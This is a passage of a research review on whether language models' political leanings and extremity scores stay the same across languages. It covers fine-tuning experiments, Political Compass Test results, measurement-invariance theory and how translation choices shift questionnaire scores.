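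The researchers made a left-wing and a right-wing version of both Phi-3.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. They trained each version on 10,000 sentences from English-language party manifestos from seven countries, half of them left-wing and half right-wing. Each sentence appeared twice, with the answer options in opposite orders, which made 20,000 examples. The training method, direct preference optimisation, uses a preferred and a rejected answer to the same prompt and adjusts the model to make the preferred one more likely. For the left-wing version, the preferred answer was to agree with left-wing sentences and disagree with right-wing ones. Because there were equal numbers of each, the model couldn't do well by learning to agree with everything.

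On most issues, the models moved in the intended direction in all five languages. The shift to the right was larger, which Weeber and colleagues attribute to the models starting on the left. After the training, Phi-3.5 showed no significant differences between languages on any issue. Llama-3.1 showed one, on the welfare state, after the right-wing training. These results are hard to explain if the models hold separate opinions in each language, since none of the training sentences were in German, French, Spanish or Italian.

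However, a uniform shift doesn't mean that the scores were equal to begin with. A model might score −0.5 in English and −0.2 in Turkish. If English training raised both scores by 0.6, to 0.1 and 0.4, the shift would have carried over completely, but the gap of 0.3 would remain. A model's answers can have a part that is common to all languages and a part that depends on the language, and English training may change only the common part. The gaps in these five languages were small both before and after the training. In languages with larger gaps, the same experiment could produce the same uniform shift and leave the gaps unchanged.

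The experiment also tested transfer in only one direction. Most training text is in English, so opinions may pass more easily from English to Italian than from Italian to English. Weeber and colleagues suggest training in other languages to find out. They also note that Choenni and colleagues trained models on text in Persian, Korean, Hindi or Russian, tested their cultural values in 12 languages, and found that the values changed differently across languages. The models were older and the tests measured cultural values rather than party politics, but the result is a reason not to assume that all training carries over evenly.

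After the training, the share of answers that clearly agreed or disagreed fell from 99.4% to 96.3% in English and from 98.1% to 86.5% in French. The two sets of figures cover different groups of models, so the comparison is rough. Weeber and colleagues suggest that the trained models may sometimes have replied in English, which their answer-reading program would not have recognised. Even so, losing this many answers could not produce a shift in the same direction in every language.

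Weeber and colleagues also had the models write short opinion pieces, to check that the training had affected more than the choice between two options. Another model, Llama-3.1-70B, judged the texts. Almost all the models still leaned left, the left-trained ones most and the right-trained ones least. This confirms that the training changed how the models write about politics, but the results are given per model rather than per language, so they don't help determine whether opinions carry over between languages.

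### Language compared with an assigned ideology

Gurgurov and colleagues found some of their largest departures from the general pattern outside Western Europe, in languages such as Persian and Turkish. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) gave the Political Compass Test to eight open models (four sizes of Google's Gemma 3 and four of Alibaba's Qwen 3) in 14 languages, including Persian, Slovenian and Bulgarian. They tested each model without an assigned viewpoint, and also told it to answer as a centrist or as a supporter of one of the test's four quadrants, such as the authoritarian right.

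For each model and assigned role, they drew 300 combinations of language, instructions, answer labels, option order and other features, and repeated this at three levels of numerical precision. They calculated each score as a weighted average, using the probabilities the model gave to the four options rather than a written answer.

Apart from the assigned role, language was one of the largest influences on the scores, often moving them by about 0.5 to 0.8 points. But it rarely changed the order of the roles. In all the languages, a model told to be on the libertarian left scored closer to that quadrant than to the authoritarian right. Debevc and colleagues conclude that the models probably apply one broadly shared picture of political ideology, while translations and the way a model handles each language shift the scores slightly. They found no simple divide between languages with a lot of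 training text and those with little, since Slovenian, Bulgarian and Persian could move the scores about as much as French or German.

Assigned roles are meant to push the model towards the edges of the chart, so the effect of language looks small in comparison. Gemma 3 12B scored −2.73 on the economic axis without a role, −7.42 as a Marxist and +6.94 as a supporter of laissez-faire economics. A language effect of 0.8 points is small next to that range of more than 14 points, but it is almost 30% of the model's distance from zero without a role. People who ask a chatbot about politics seldom give it a political role first, so the score without a role matters more to them.

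The largest gap between two languages is also wider than the effect of 0.5 to 0.8 points, because Debevc and colleagues measure each effect as a standard deviation, the typical distance from the average. If the effects of the 14 languages follow a bell curve, the two furthest apart will usually differ by about 3.4 standard deviations, or 1.7 to 2.7 points. Some earlier studies found larger differences. Helwe and colleagues reported an average distance of 3.15 points from the centre of a model's own results, although they measured it across both axes together.

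The scoring method probably explains part of the difference. Suppose a model gives "agree" a probability of 55% and "disagree" 45% in English, and the reverse in Turkish. If it has to choose, its answer changes from "agree" to "disagree", but its probability-weighted score moves by only a tenth of the distance between the two options. Weighting by probability removes a lot of noise and better measures the model's average tendency, but it also makes the model look more consistent across languages than it would to someone who sees only the chosen answer.

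The study also measures extremity directly, by how often a model's most likely answer was one of the two strongest options. Without a role, Gemma 3 27B chose them on 61% of the economic statements. When told to be a centrist, it did so on 21%, though its answers pointed left or right in similar proportions. Gemma 3 1B, the smallest model, chose the strongest options on 79% of the economic statements, more than any other model, but its answers favoured neither side, so its average score was near the centre. Debevc and colleagues don't break this measure down by language, so they provide no direct evidence on whether the habit of choosing the strongest options carries over.

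### Sentiment towards politicians

The evidence so far comes from models responding to political statements, but Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025) tested political lean indirectly in *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*. They took 450 sentences from European news articles, inserted the names of 1,319 politicians one at a time, and asked seven models whether each sentence was positive, neutral or negative about the person named. Because only the name changes, an unbiased model should give a sentence the same label whichever politician it names. The test covered English, French, Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Chinese and produced nearly 25 million labels.

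In all six languages, the models were more favourable to politicians of the left, centre-left and centre than to those of the right and far right. Most of this pattern disappeared when the researchers replaced the real names with invented ones that matched the politicians' country, sex and year of birth, so the models were responding mainly to what they had learned about the politicians. Native speakers checked the Russian, Arabic and Chinese translations, and professionals translated the French and Spanish, so poor translation is less of a concern here than in many of the questionnaire studies.

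The direction of the bias carried over between languages, but the bias was weaker in Russian, Arabic and Chinese than in the three Western languages. In Arabic, this may reflect lower accuracy rather than milder politics, because a model that misunderstands a sentence or doesn't recognise the politician's name has less opportunity to show a bias. In preliminary trials, Arabic had the lowest accuracy of the three languages tested. With one version of the prompt, Mistral-7B had an F1 score of 0.65 in English and 0.24 in Arabic.

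The differences between models support this explanation. Llama 3 70B showed a significant bias against far-right politicians in Arabic, but the 8B version did not. Qwen-72B's labels were also more alike across languages than those of Qwen-7B. Elbouanani and colleagues conclude that larger models have stronger biases that vary less between languages. Aya-Expanse-32B, which Cohere trained for multilingual use, showed a clearer bias than the other models in Arabic, Russian and Chinese. The researchers suggest this is because its training relied heavily on text translated from English and other well-resourced languages, which would spread the same opinions across languages.

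### Disputes between countries

Lim and Röttger found that models write more favourably about China in Chinese. In *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025) used a more restrictive task and reported only marginal differences between languages. They gave models two opposing national accounts of each of 109 historical events involving the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union or China. The models could choose either account, call both equally correct or call both wrong. The researchers machine-translated the English prompts into Russian, French and Chinese.

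The detailed results are less uniform. Fourteen of the events set the United States against China. The table shows how many times each model sided with each country, with the count for English first and the count for Chinese second. In the remaining events, the model judged the two accounts equally right or equally wrong.

| Model | Sided with the US | Sided with China |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 11 → 8 | 3 → 6 |
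| GigaChat-Max | 10 → 7 | 2 → 3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 4 → 7 | 3 → 3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 → 6 | 3 → 4 |

Together, the four models sided with the United States 29 times in English and 28 times in Chinese. The total hardly changed because two models moved away from the American account and two moved towards it. The total for China rose from 11 to 16, and no model sided with China less often in Chinese. Lim and Röttger found a shift in the same direction. But with so few events, a difference of one to three per model could easily be chance, so the results can neither confirm the shift nor rule it out.

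An explicit instruction had a much larger effect than language. When Salnikov and colleagues told the models in English to answer as a Chinese patriot, each sided with China in at least 13 of the 14 events.

### The languages and models behind the evidence

The best evidence for shared opinions comes from five related or neighbouring languages, all with plenty of training text and from countries with broadly similar party systems. Weeber and colleagues chose them partly because statements from European elections might make little sense elsewhere, and they accept that Chinese or Arabic could give different results. They expect opinions in a language with less training text to depart less from those in English, since the model has had less chance to learn separate opinions in it. On this point, Debevc and colleagues saw no simple pattern, while Gurgurov and colleagues found clear departures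 in Slovenian and Persian.

Another limit is that Weeber and colleagues dropped models whose answers changed when someone paraphrased the question. They had good reason to, because such a model has no stable opinion that could carry over, and its random changes would look like differences between languages. On average, the models passed about as many stability tests in each of the five languages, so the filter doesn't seem to have removed models mainly for failing in one particular language.

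Still, the filter removed some of the models most likely to have different opinions in different languages. All four bilingual models failed it. Each was a version of Occiglot, a family of European open models, and covered English and one of the other four languages. Mistral 7B also failed, although Helwe and colleagues had included a model of that name in their comparison of languages. The finding that opinions carry over therefore applies to fairly stable models, and doesn't show that published scores for unstable ones are comparable.

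But the filter can't explain the whole disagreement. Llama-3.1-8B passed it and showed no significant differences between languages before the political training, yet Gurgurov and colleagues found significant differences in the same model. The two studies used different questionnaires, sets of languages and statistical tests, and any of these could be the reason.

Most of the models are also small or old by current standards. GPT-3.5 Turbo dates from 2023, and the two models given political training have 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. Even the September 2026 study by Debevc and colleagues used Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, both from 2025. None of these four studies covers a model released since the summer of 2026. Larger models behaved more alike across languages, which suggests that newer ones may be steadier, and GPT-5.4, a more recent OpenAI model, was 98% consistent in a test on Swiss votes.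 None of these studies repeated the English-only political training on a model of that size.

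## The case that scores from different languages are not on one scale

Both previous views assume that a score of −4 means the same in English and Persian. On a third view, researchers must establish this before they can ask whether a model's politics differ between languages. If the Persian version of a questionnaire produces higher scores for the same opinions, a gap between the English and Persian scores may come from the questionnaire, and equal scores may hide a real difference in opinions.

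The view comes from survey research, where the same problem arises whenever people in different countries answer a translated questionnaire. Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues (2023), in *Measurement invariance in the social sciences*, stress that groups can score differently on an invariant measure. If a questionnaire is invariant across French and German respondents, researchers can take even a large difference between their scores at face value. An earlier review they cite found that few comparative studies in sociology and political science test for invariance before comparing groups.

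### Intercepts and slopes

The standard definition, which the psychometrician William Meredith published in 1993, can be written as

F(score | position, language) = F(score | position)

where F is the probability distribution of the scores. Among respondents with the same position, in other words, the language makes no difference to how likely each score is. Researchers usually test a simpler version, in which a straight line links the score to the position:

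score = a + b × position

The position is the underlying opinion, which nobody can observe directly. The intercept *a* is the score of a respondent whose position is 0, and the slope *b* is the number of points the score rises when the position moves one unit to the right. The formula leaves out random error, which shrinks when a study averages many runs. Each language can have its own *a* and *b*, and survey researchers distinguish three levels of invariance according to which of these values, if any, the languages share.

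| Level | What the languages share | What researchers can compare between languages |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | The same questions measure the position | No amounts |
| Metric | Also the slope *b* | Changes and gaps measured within each language |
| Scalar | Also the intercept *a* | The scores themselves |

Suppose a developer retrains a model and its position moves from p₁ to p₂. Its score changes by (a + b × p₂) − (a + b × p₁) = b × (p₂ − p₁). The intercept a cancels, so if the slope b is the same in English and French, a two-point change in score means the same amount of movement in both. If the slope is 1 in English and 0.5 in French, a two-point change means two units of movement in English and four in French.

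Comparing one English score with one French score is more demanding. If the slopes (b) are equal, the difference between the scores is (a in English − a in French) + b × (difference in position). This difference reflects the positions alone only if the intercepts (a) are also equal.

The evidence for the first two views therefore depends on different assumptions. Weeber and colleagues trained models on English manifestos and compared how far the scores shifted in five languages, which requires equal slopes. Gurgurov and colleagues compared score levels and found English answers further left than Turkish ones. Comparing levels requires equal intercepts as well as equal slopes.

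### Why extremity also needs a midpoint

An extremity score's midpoint *m* corresponds to the position (m − a) ÷ b. If the languages differ in *a* or *b*, the same *m* will generally correspond to a different position in each. Even if they share both, someone has to decide that this position is the political middle for speakers of both languages.

Suppose two models have positions of −4 and +4, and the English questionnaire measures them exactly. The French version has the same slope but adds 1 to every score. The left-wing model now scores −3 and looks milder in French, while the right-wing model scores +5 and looks more extreme. Neither model's position has changed, and the gap between them is still 8 points. If the French version instead has a steeper slope of 1.25 and no offset, the scores become −5 and +5, so both models look more extreme.

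Most models studied so far lean left in English. If the questionnaire in another language shifts scores to the right, nearly all of these models will look more moderate in that language, and readers could easily mistake this for a real political difference.

However, an offset that affects every model equally can't explain all of the published results. In Yuksel and colleagues' study, ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini had almost the same social score in English but were more than 5 points apart in Persian. That gap is too wide for a single Persian line with any plausible slope. Either at least one model's position changed, or the line differs between models as well as between languages. The second possibility is hard to rule out because each published score would then depend on three unknowns: the intercept, the slope and the position.

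### Questions that work differently in two languages

A questionnaire score is a total, and each question has its own line. The total's intercept and slope are the sums of the questions' intercepts and slopes, so errors in single questions can cancel out or add up. On the Political Compass Test, one extra weighted point on an economic statement moves the economic coordinate by 0.125, so an offset of 1 takes eight such points in the same direction.

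Differential item functioning occurs when people in two groups tend to answer a question differently despite having the same underlying position. The term comes from educational testing, where it describes a question that equally able pupils from two groups are not equally likely to answer correctly. *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) illustrates the problem with an example from the economist Amartya Sen. Among Indian states, people in Kerala live longest but report the most illness, while people in Bihar, where medical care is poor, report the least. Americans report even more illness than Keralans, so the answers, taken literally, would make Bihar the healthiest of the three.

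Scores can differ because respondents draw the lines between answer options in different places. King and colleagues imagine a survey that asks people whether they are elderly, middle-aged, young adults or children. In a country with low life expectancy, "elderly" may start at 40. Two people of the same age in different countries can then give different answers, although both understood the question and answered honestly. Translating the options can shift the boundary between "agree" and "strongly agree" in the same way. The guarantees in the table are also weaker for questionnaires with a few ordered options. *Does strict invariance matter?* (Tse, Lai and Zhang, 2023) shows that equal slopes and intercepts only partly justify comparing group averages from such questionnaires.

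Researchers also can't fix the scores by subtracting one constant per language. *AIPsychoBench* (2025) gave language models human psychological questionnaires in several languages. The largest gap between Arabic and English was on a set of questions about God's love as a source of self-worth, where Arabic scores were higher by an average of 20.2% of the maximum score. These gaps may be partly real, but they varied between sets of questions as well as between languages, so a constant that corrected one set would distort another.

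### Anchoring vignettes

King and colleagues proposed a way to measure and correct for differences in how people use answer options. Respondents rate themselves, and then use the same options to rate several fictional people, each described in a short text called an anchoring vignette. Everyone reads the same descriptions, so if two respondents rate the same fictional person differently, they must be using the options differently.

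They tried this on political efficacy, how much say people feel they have in getting the government to deal with issues they care about. All five fictional people lacked clean drinking water. Alison and her neighbours were backing an opposition candidate who had promised to fix the problem and looked likely to win. Moses, at the other end of the scale, couldn't vote, believed that nobody in government cared, and suffered in silence.

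In 2002, 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico answered. In their raw answers, the Mexicans reported having less say than the Chinese did, although Mexican voters had recently removed the ruling party in a free election and nothing similar had happened in China. King and colleagues then recoded each person's own answer by where it fell among that person's ratings of the vignettes. This reversed the order of the countries and showed that 40% of the Chinese respondents had rated their own say below that of Moses.

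With two vignettes and numerical ratings, the correction follows from the equation of the line. Define the first fictional person's position as 0 and the second's as 1. A respondent rates them z₁ = a and z₂ = a + b, and gives a self-rating of y = a + b × position. Solving for the position gives

position = (y − z₁) ÷ (z₂ − z₁)

The resulting position does not depend on the respondent's own intercept and slope. Suppose that in English a model rates the two people −6 and +6 and itself −4. It is 2 points from the first person, and the two people are 12 points apart, so its position is 2 ÷ 12, or about 0.17. If the French scale adds 1 to every rating, the ratings become −5, +7 and −3, and the position is still about 0.17.

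The method assumes response consistency, meaning that respondents use the answer options in the same way for themselves and for the fictional people. It also assumes vignette equivalence, meaning that everyone understands each description in the same way, apart from random error. Vignettes correct for differences in how respondents use the answer options, but not for a question that means something different in each language.

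### Whether vignettes could work for language models

The method would be fairly simple to adapt to a political questionnaire. For each statement, the model would rate how strongly it agrees and how strongly several people described to it would agree. These might include someone who wants the state to own the railways and someone who wants to sell the public hospitals. A model can rate hundreds of these people in separate conversations, which would be impractical in a human survey. If it ranks them in a different order in different languages, at least one of the assumptions has failed or the ratings are too noisy to use.

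Response consistency is the more doubtful assumption for a chatbot. Developers train chatbots to be careful about stating their own political opinions, and this caution may not extend to guessing a fictional person's opinion. If a model softens its own answers in English but not in Persian, and rates the fictional people the same way in both languages, the correction will not remove the difference.

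Vignette equivalence depends on how well the descriptions are translated and how well the model reads each language. Local politics can also interfere, since support for public health insurance is a left-wing position in the United States but an ordinary one in much of Europe. The descriptions therefore have to list concrete policies and leave out labels such as "moderate".

Some existing data could serve as a rough substitute. In Debevc and colleagues' study, Gemma 3 12B's economic score when it played no role was, by the formula above, about a third of the way from its score as a Marxist to its score as a supporter of laissez-faire economics. Comparing this fraction between languages would remove any offset or stretching that affected all three scores equally. The comparison would only work if the model played an equally left-wing Marxist in every language. Playing a role is also a different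 task from rating a described person.

### Whether human tests measure anything in a model

The argument so far assumes that a model has a position that the questionnaire can measure. In *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) question this assumption for human tests in general. A heart-rate monitor strapped to a robot arm may show a number even though the robot has no pulse. They call it an "ontological error" to treat a model's score on a human test as strong evidence of the human trait.

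Critics object that a language model doesn't belong to the group of people a test was designed for. Test designers choose and weight questions by studying how a particular group, such as English-speaking adults, answers them. Critics add that the trait being measured may not apply to language models, because psychologists derived it from patterns in human behaviour.

The objection has some experimental support, though from personality tests. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 a 60-item questionnaire designed to measure five separate traits. They collected 100 completed questionnaires in each of several conditions. In most conditions, they gave the model a different short character description each time. Human answers fall into five groups, one for each trait, but none of the models'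 answers did, so even the lowest level of invariance failed between humans and models.

This doesn't show that political questionnaires fail in the same way, and all three models are old. Researchers can still compare a model's English and French scores if both summarise the same tendency, even one with no human equivalent. They would need further evidence to call the model politically extreme in the sense that a voter can be.

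### One model is not a population

Tests of invariance estimate slopes from how the answers to different questions vary together, so they need many respondents with different positions. It isn't obvious who the respondents are when only one model is being tested. In the 2023 experiment, Sühr and colleagues also ran the questionnaire without character descriptions. The answers varied too little for the analysis, even when the researchers raised the temperature, the setting that controls randomness. Character descriptions create enough variation, but that variation may reflect the model's skill at playing characters more than any opinion of its own.

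Treating different models as the respondents avoids this. But *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) points out that panels of 11 to 20 models are too small for the usual statistics. A test that should give a false alarm 5% of the time may give one 8% to 12% of the time.

Testing single questions for differential item functioning is harder still, because it requires comparing respondents who have the same underlying position in both languages. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026), a study of ability tests for language models, calls this matching ill-defined because the language changes how well models perform overall. Matching is also circular for political tests, because a researcher would already need to know whether a model's politics change with the language in order to match its English and Persian positions.

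Even full scalar invariance wouldn't guarantee that two individual scores are comparable. Sočan (2026) proves in *Beyond Scalar Invariance* that people from two groups with the same test score can still have different expected positions if the groups differ in their average position or if the test is less reliable in one of them. If the averages are equal, the expected distance from the average is the observed distance multiplied by the reliability, a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the reliability is 0.9 in English and 0.7 in Sindhi, and a model scores 2 units from the average in both. The expected distances are 1.8 and 1.4, so the same score indicates a milder position in Sindhi. The error grows with distance from the average, so it is largest for the most extreme scores.

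### Whether strict invariance is too much to ask

Human surveys often fail these tests too. In *The Index of Emancipative Values*, Sokolov (2018) found that a widely used index of support for personal freedom wasn't invariant across countries or cultural zones. One component, on pro-choice values, was comparable under a less strict test. *Measurement Invariance of Liberal and Authoritarian Notions of Democracy* tested two measures of how people understand democracy in 60 countries. The liberal measure fell short of the level needed for accurate comparisons, and the authoritarian one failed even the configural test.

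The political scientist Christian Welzel, who helped develop the index, thinks the tests are at fault. *Against the Mainstream* presents his side's argument that failures of invariance are an arithmetical result of comparing groups with very different averages on a scale with fixed ends. If nearly everyone in one country strongly agrees with a statement, their answers can't vary much, and the estimated slope flattens even though the question works as intended. Language models could produce the same effect when most of their answers are the strongest option. This explanation doesn't solve the problem for measuring extremity, because scores at the end of the scale still understate how far apart two positions are.

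Welzel and Ronald Inglehart also argued, in *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence* (2016), that researchers should judge a measure mainly by whether it correlates with the things it should be related to. On this approach, an index can be a sum of chosen components, such as the policies someone supports, even if the components don't vary together. Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues, in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, reply that Welzel's side gives too little theoretical reason to treat values this way and ignores how much harder it makes checking a questionnaire.

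Applied to language models, Welzel's approach avoids much of Sühr and colleagues' objection, because a score that only records which policies a model endorses doesn't require the model to have a hidden political trait. The policies still have to mean the same in every language, though, and the score should predict something else, such as the slant of the essays the model writes. Evidence on related questionnaires isn't encouraging. Didenko and colleagues cite a study, STONIC, that compared the personal values models expressed in a questionnaire with those in their free-text replies to described situations. The median rank correlation within a model was only 0.04.

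One common statistical compromise is to allow comparisons if at least half of the questions on a topic work the same way in every group. Another, called alignment, estimates the averages while allowing some slopes and intercepts to differ. It produced reasonably precise national averages for the liberal measure of democracy. Both methods still need a population of respondents.

### Comparisons that survive without invariance

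The order of models can be compared across languages even if slopes and intercepts differ. If each language has one rising line that relates position to score for every model, the model furthest to the left in English will also be furthest to the left in Russian, as long as the models' positions don't change between languages. Didenko and colleagues gave 20 models pairs of defensible choices that reflect different cultural values, and tested 11 of the models in Russian as well as English. The order of the models was stable across languages, topics and assigned roles, even where scores shifted by more than 20% of the scale. The order was less stable on the Political Compass Test. Levy Yeyati and colleagues found that four or five of the ten pairs of models swapped places in Spanish or French, depending on the language and axis, though some of those pairs had close scores.

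Ranking models by extremity is riskier than ranking them by position. In the earlier example, the models at −4 and +4 are equally extreme in English, but the French offset makes the right-wing model look more extreme. On a single axis, the extremity ranking is safe only if all the models are on the same side of the midpoint in both languages, because ranking by extremity is then equivalent to ranking by position.

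We can sometimes also tell which side of the midpoint a model is on without knowing the exact offset, if there is reason to think the offset is small. For example, if the slopes are equal and the offset is at most 2 points, a model that scores −6 in Turkish is left of the English midpoint, but one that scores −1 could be on either side.

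## How much of the difference comes from translation and wording

Translation is the simplest reason why scores in two languages might not be on the same scale. Researchers can test this by changing the wording within a language. The best evidence comes from English, Spanish and French, where most of the large gaps between languages remained when researchers replaced the official translations of the Political Compass Test with new ones. Rewording the questions mattered more, moving some scores as far as a change of language does and removing or reversing some of the gaps.

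### How a translation changes a question

The Wahl-O-Mat is a German voting advice application that the Federal Agency for Civic Education publishes before major elections. Its statements are available only in German, so two groups of researchers translated them to compare models' answers in German and English. *Assessing Political Bias in Large Language Models* (Rettenberger, Reischl and Schutera, 2024) used the 38 statements for the 2024 European election, and *Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) used the 38 for the 2025 German federal election. Both papers print the German and English versions side by side. Most of the translations are close, but some change the political question.

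| Study | German wording, with its literal meaning | English version |
|---|---|---|
| Rettenberger and colleagues | Abortion should be *straffrei möglich* (possible without punishment) | "decriminalized and freely available" |
| Rettenberger and colleagues | Foreign stakes in critical infrastructure should be *stärker beschränkt* (restricted more) | "more strictly regulated" |
| Rettenberger and colleagues | The EU should keep investing in *Rüstungsprojekte* (armaments projects) | "defense projects" |
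| Exler and colleagues | People who keep refusing jobs should have their benefit *gestrichen* (withdrawn) | "cut" |
| Exler and colleagues | Property tax *soll weiterhin umgelegt werden dürfen* (landlords should still be allowed to pass it on) | "should continue to be passed on to tenants" |

The English abortion statement is stronger than the German one. Someone who opposes punishment but wants limits on access could agree with the German and disagree with the English. In translation, the property tax statement changes from a permission to a recommendation. The other verbs become weaker, since a government can regulate investors without limiting their stakes, and "cut" can mean "reduce". "Armaments" and "defense" can describe the same projects, but "defense" sounds more favourable. Party labels have the same problem. Exler and colleagues describe the FDP, a pro-market German party, as "right,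 liberal", which sounds like a contradiction in American English.

A translation can also introduce an ambiguity. One German statement would allow wolf hunting wherever it doesn't endanger the *Bestand*, the stock of wolves. The English translation uses "the population", which could also mean the people who live there.

Even careful translators make different choices. Exler and colleagues translated *straffrei* as "exempt from punishment", with no mention of availability. Both questionnaires include an item on whether to *verwerfen* the goal of climate neutrality. One English version translates the verb as "abandon" and the other as "reject". Neither is wrong, but only "abandon" implies that the goal is already in place.

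Some institutions have no equivalent abroad. The 2025 questionnaire asks about the *Bürgergeld*, a basic benefit for people without enough income, and the *Schuldenbremse*, a constitutional limit on government borrowing. "Citizen's allowance" and "debt brake" are accurate translations, but a model that reads them in English may answer from general views about welfare or public debt, whereas the German words are associated with particular disputes between parties. The 2024 questionnaire has a related problem because its English version translates *soziale Grundsicherung*, or basic income support, as "social security", which many Americans would take to mean the state pension.

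### Why answer labels matter for extremity

Answer labels can be uneven too. A common French version of "strongly agree" is *tout à fait d'accord*, which is closer to "completely agree".

The scoring weights of the Political Compass Test show how much this could matter. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) list the reconstructed weights for every answer in *Same Model, Different Politics*, an April working paper that preceded their study of three languages. If a respondent gives the left-wing answer to all 18 economic statements but always chooses the milder option, the weights add up to −51 and the economic coordinate is −51 ÷ 8 + 0.38, or about −6.0. With the stronger option each time, the sum is −83 and the coordinate is −10.0. On the social axis, a respondent who gives the libertarian answer throughout scores about −5.5 with the milder options and −10.0 with the stronger ones.

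Labels alone could therefore move such a respondent's score by four units or more on each axis, even if the respondent took the same side on every statement. A single mistranslated statement has less effect, because switching between "agree" and "disagree" on one statement moves the economic coordinate by 0.5 to 1.0 and the social coordinate by 0.15 to 0.36.

### How survey researchers translate

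Large academic surveys treat translation as part of designing the questionnaire. *ESS Round 11 Translation Guidelines* (Dorer, 2022) sets out the translation procedure for the European Social Survey, which repeats the same questions in many countries. The procedure is called TRAPD, short for translation, review, adjudication, pretesting and documentation.

At least two translators work from English into their mother tongue, and they should live in the country where the survey will take place. The survey recommends parallel translation, in which each translator independently produces a complete version. The translators and a reviewer who knows about questionnaire design then compare the versions statement by statement and agree on one. An adjudicator settles any remaining disagreements. The team tests the questionnaire on respondents before the main survey, revises it if necessary and records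 its decisions.

A translator who works alone has blind spots and cannot discuss alternatives. With two versions of the same statement, the team can see differences such as "abandon" and "reject" and discuss which better matches the original. The European Social Survey's *Translation Assessment* explains that an outside company also checks the language of the final versions, and that the national teams look for formal differences from the English.

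Some translation problems can only be solved by changing the original wording. *Advance translation in the 5th round of the European Social Survey (ESS)* (Dorer, 2011) describes trial translations into French and Polish that two teams made while the English questionnaire was still a draft. If a phrase proved untranslatable, the designers could change the English. Researchers who give an existing political test to language models don't have this option.

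Back-translation is a cheaper and widely used check. A second translator puts the translated questionnaire back into the original language, and the researchers compare the result with the original. The weakness is that nobody assesses the translation in its own language. Behr and Hanke (2019), in *Assessment of Questionnaire Translations*, give three examples from German:

- An English item about charities mentioned "campaigning". It came back as "election campaigning", which exposed a real mistake.
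- "I have felt downhearted and depressed" came back as "I've felt low and depressed". This looks fine, but the German version used *depressiv*, which is closer to a medical condition than to a passing mood.
- "A club, society or an association" came back as "an association, a collective or a federation", which looks like an error although the German was acceptable.

Back-translation could also miss the problem in the wolf statement, as in the second example. A sensible back-translator would see from the context that "the population" meant wolves and write *Bestand* again, so the back-translation would not reveal the ambiguity in the English.

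Behr, in *Assessing the use of back translation*, compared back-translation on a 2012 European survey with checks by native speakers. Back-translation found some problems but raised a number of false alarms and missed many other problems. People comparing the same texts did not consistently find the same faults. There is less evidence that the team method produces better data. In 2019 Behr and Hanke were still planning an experiment to compare the two methods, and they expected little difference when experienced translators worked on simple questions.

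An excellent translation can also fail as a survey question. The Cross-Cultural Survey Guidelines therefore treat the quality of a translation and the performance of the translated question as separate things to check. In a human survey, pretesting helps show how the question performs. The nearest equivalent for a language model is to give it several versions of the question and see whether its answers change.

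### The official questionnaire and a second translation

Levy Yeyati and colleagues did this with the Political Compass Test on GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Qwen-2.5 and Mistral Large. They began with the official English, Spanish and French questionnaires and ran each four times per model, with some randomness so that answers could differ between runs. They sent each statement in a separate request so that earlier answers couldn't influence later ones. Of the 3,720 planned answers, 3,711 were usable, so missing answers can explain very little of what follows.

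They then used DeepL to translate the English questionnaire into Spanish and French. In Spanish, 55 of the 62 statements differed from the official version. In a third round, they reworded all three questionnaires by using DeepL to translate them into German and back.

The table gives the gaps on the economic axis. A positive number means the model scored further right in Spanish or French than in English. The rewording columns compare reworded Spanish or French with reworded English.

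| Model | Spanish, official | Spanish, DeepL | Spanish, reworded | French, official | French, DeepL | French, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2.13 | 2.66 | −0.03 | 4.78 | 5.63 | 2.59 |
| GPT-4o | −0.06 | −0.63 | −1.91 | −0.94 | −1.92 | −2.03 |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.09 | 0.25 | −1.03 | −1.72 | −1.63 | −3.06 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.00 | 0.59 | −1.47 | 0.31 | −0.47 | −0.50 |
| Mistral Large | −1.72 | −1.19 | −1.56 | −1.31 | −1.75 | −1.53 |

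With the official questionnaires, the largest gap by far is GPT-3.5's in French, at 4.78 units on the economic axis. On the weights above, that equals about seven of the 18 economic statements changing sides, too many for one or two bad translations to explain. GPT-3.5 also moved 4.18 units towards the authoritarian end of the social axis. But it is the oldest of the five models, and none of the others moved the same way. GPT-4o and Mistral Large became more libertarian in French, by 2.41 and 2.04 units, and GPT-5.2 moved to the economic left.

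Levy Yeyati and colleagues tested whether each gap between a pair of languages depended on a few statements by repeatedly drawing random sets of statements from the questionnaire and recalculating the gap. They counted a gap as robust if the range covering the middle 90% of the results did not include zero. Thirteen of the 30 gaps were robust, and none of those were for Qwen-2.5.

Twelve of the thirteen robust gaps remained robust with the DeepL translations. The exception was Mistral Large's economic gap between Spanish and English, which shrank from −1.72 to −1.19. Another six gaps became robust, and one of them, Qwen-2.5's economic gap between Spanish and French, also changed sign, from −0.31 to 1.06. Three other economic gaps changed sign, but they were small and not robust with either translation.

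The gaps between languages under the official and machine translations were closely correlated, at 0.94 or higher for every pair of languages on both axes. However, each correlation uses only five models, and GPT-3.5 is far from the other four. Without it, the economic correlation falls from 0.94 to 0.79 for Spanish and English, and from above 0.98 to 0.85 for French and English (calculated from the published gaps). Both of these comparisons also subtract the same English scores, which makes the gaps look more alike. Comparing Spanish directly with French avoids that problem, and the correlations were still 0.95 and 0.98.

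Levy Yeyati and colleagues audited all 62 statements in the official Spanish questionnaire before looking at any answers, and flagged ten that differed in meaning from the English. These ten made up 16% of the questionnaire and contributed only slightly more than their share of the total movement between Spanish and English, with 17% on the economic axis and 22% on the social axis. Removing them didn't change the direction of any robust gap.

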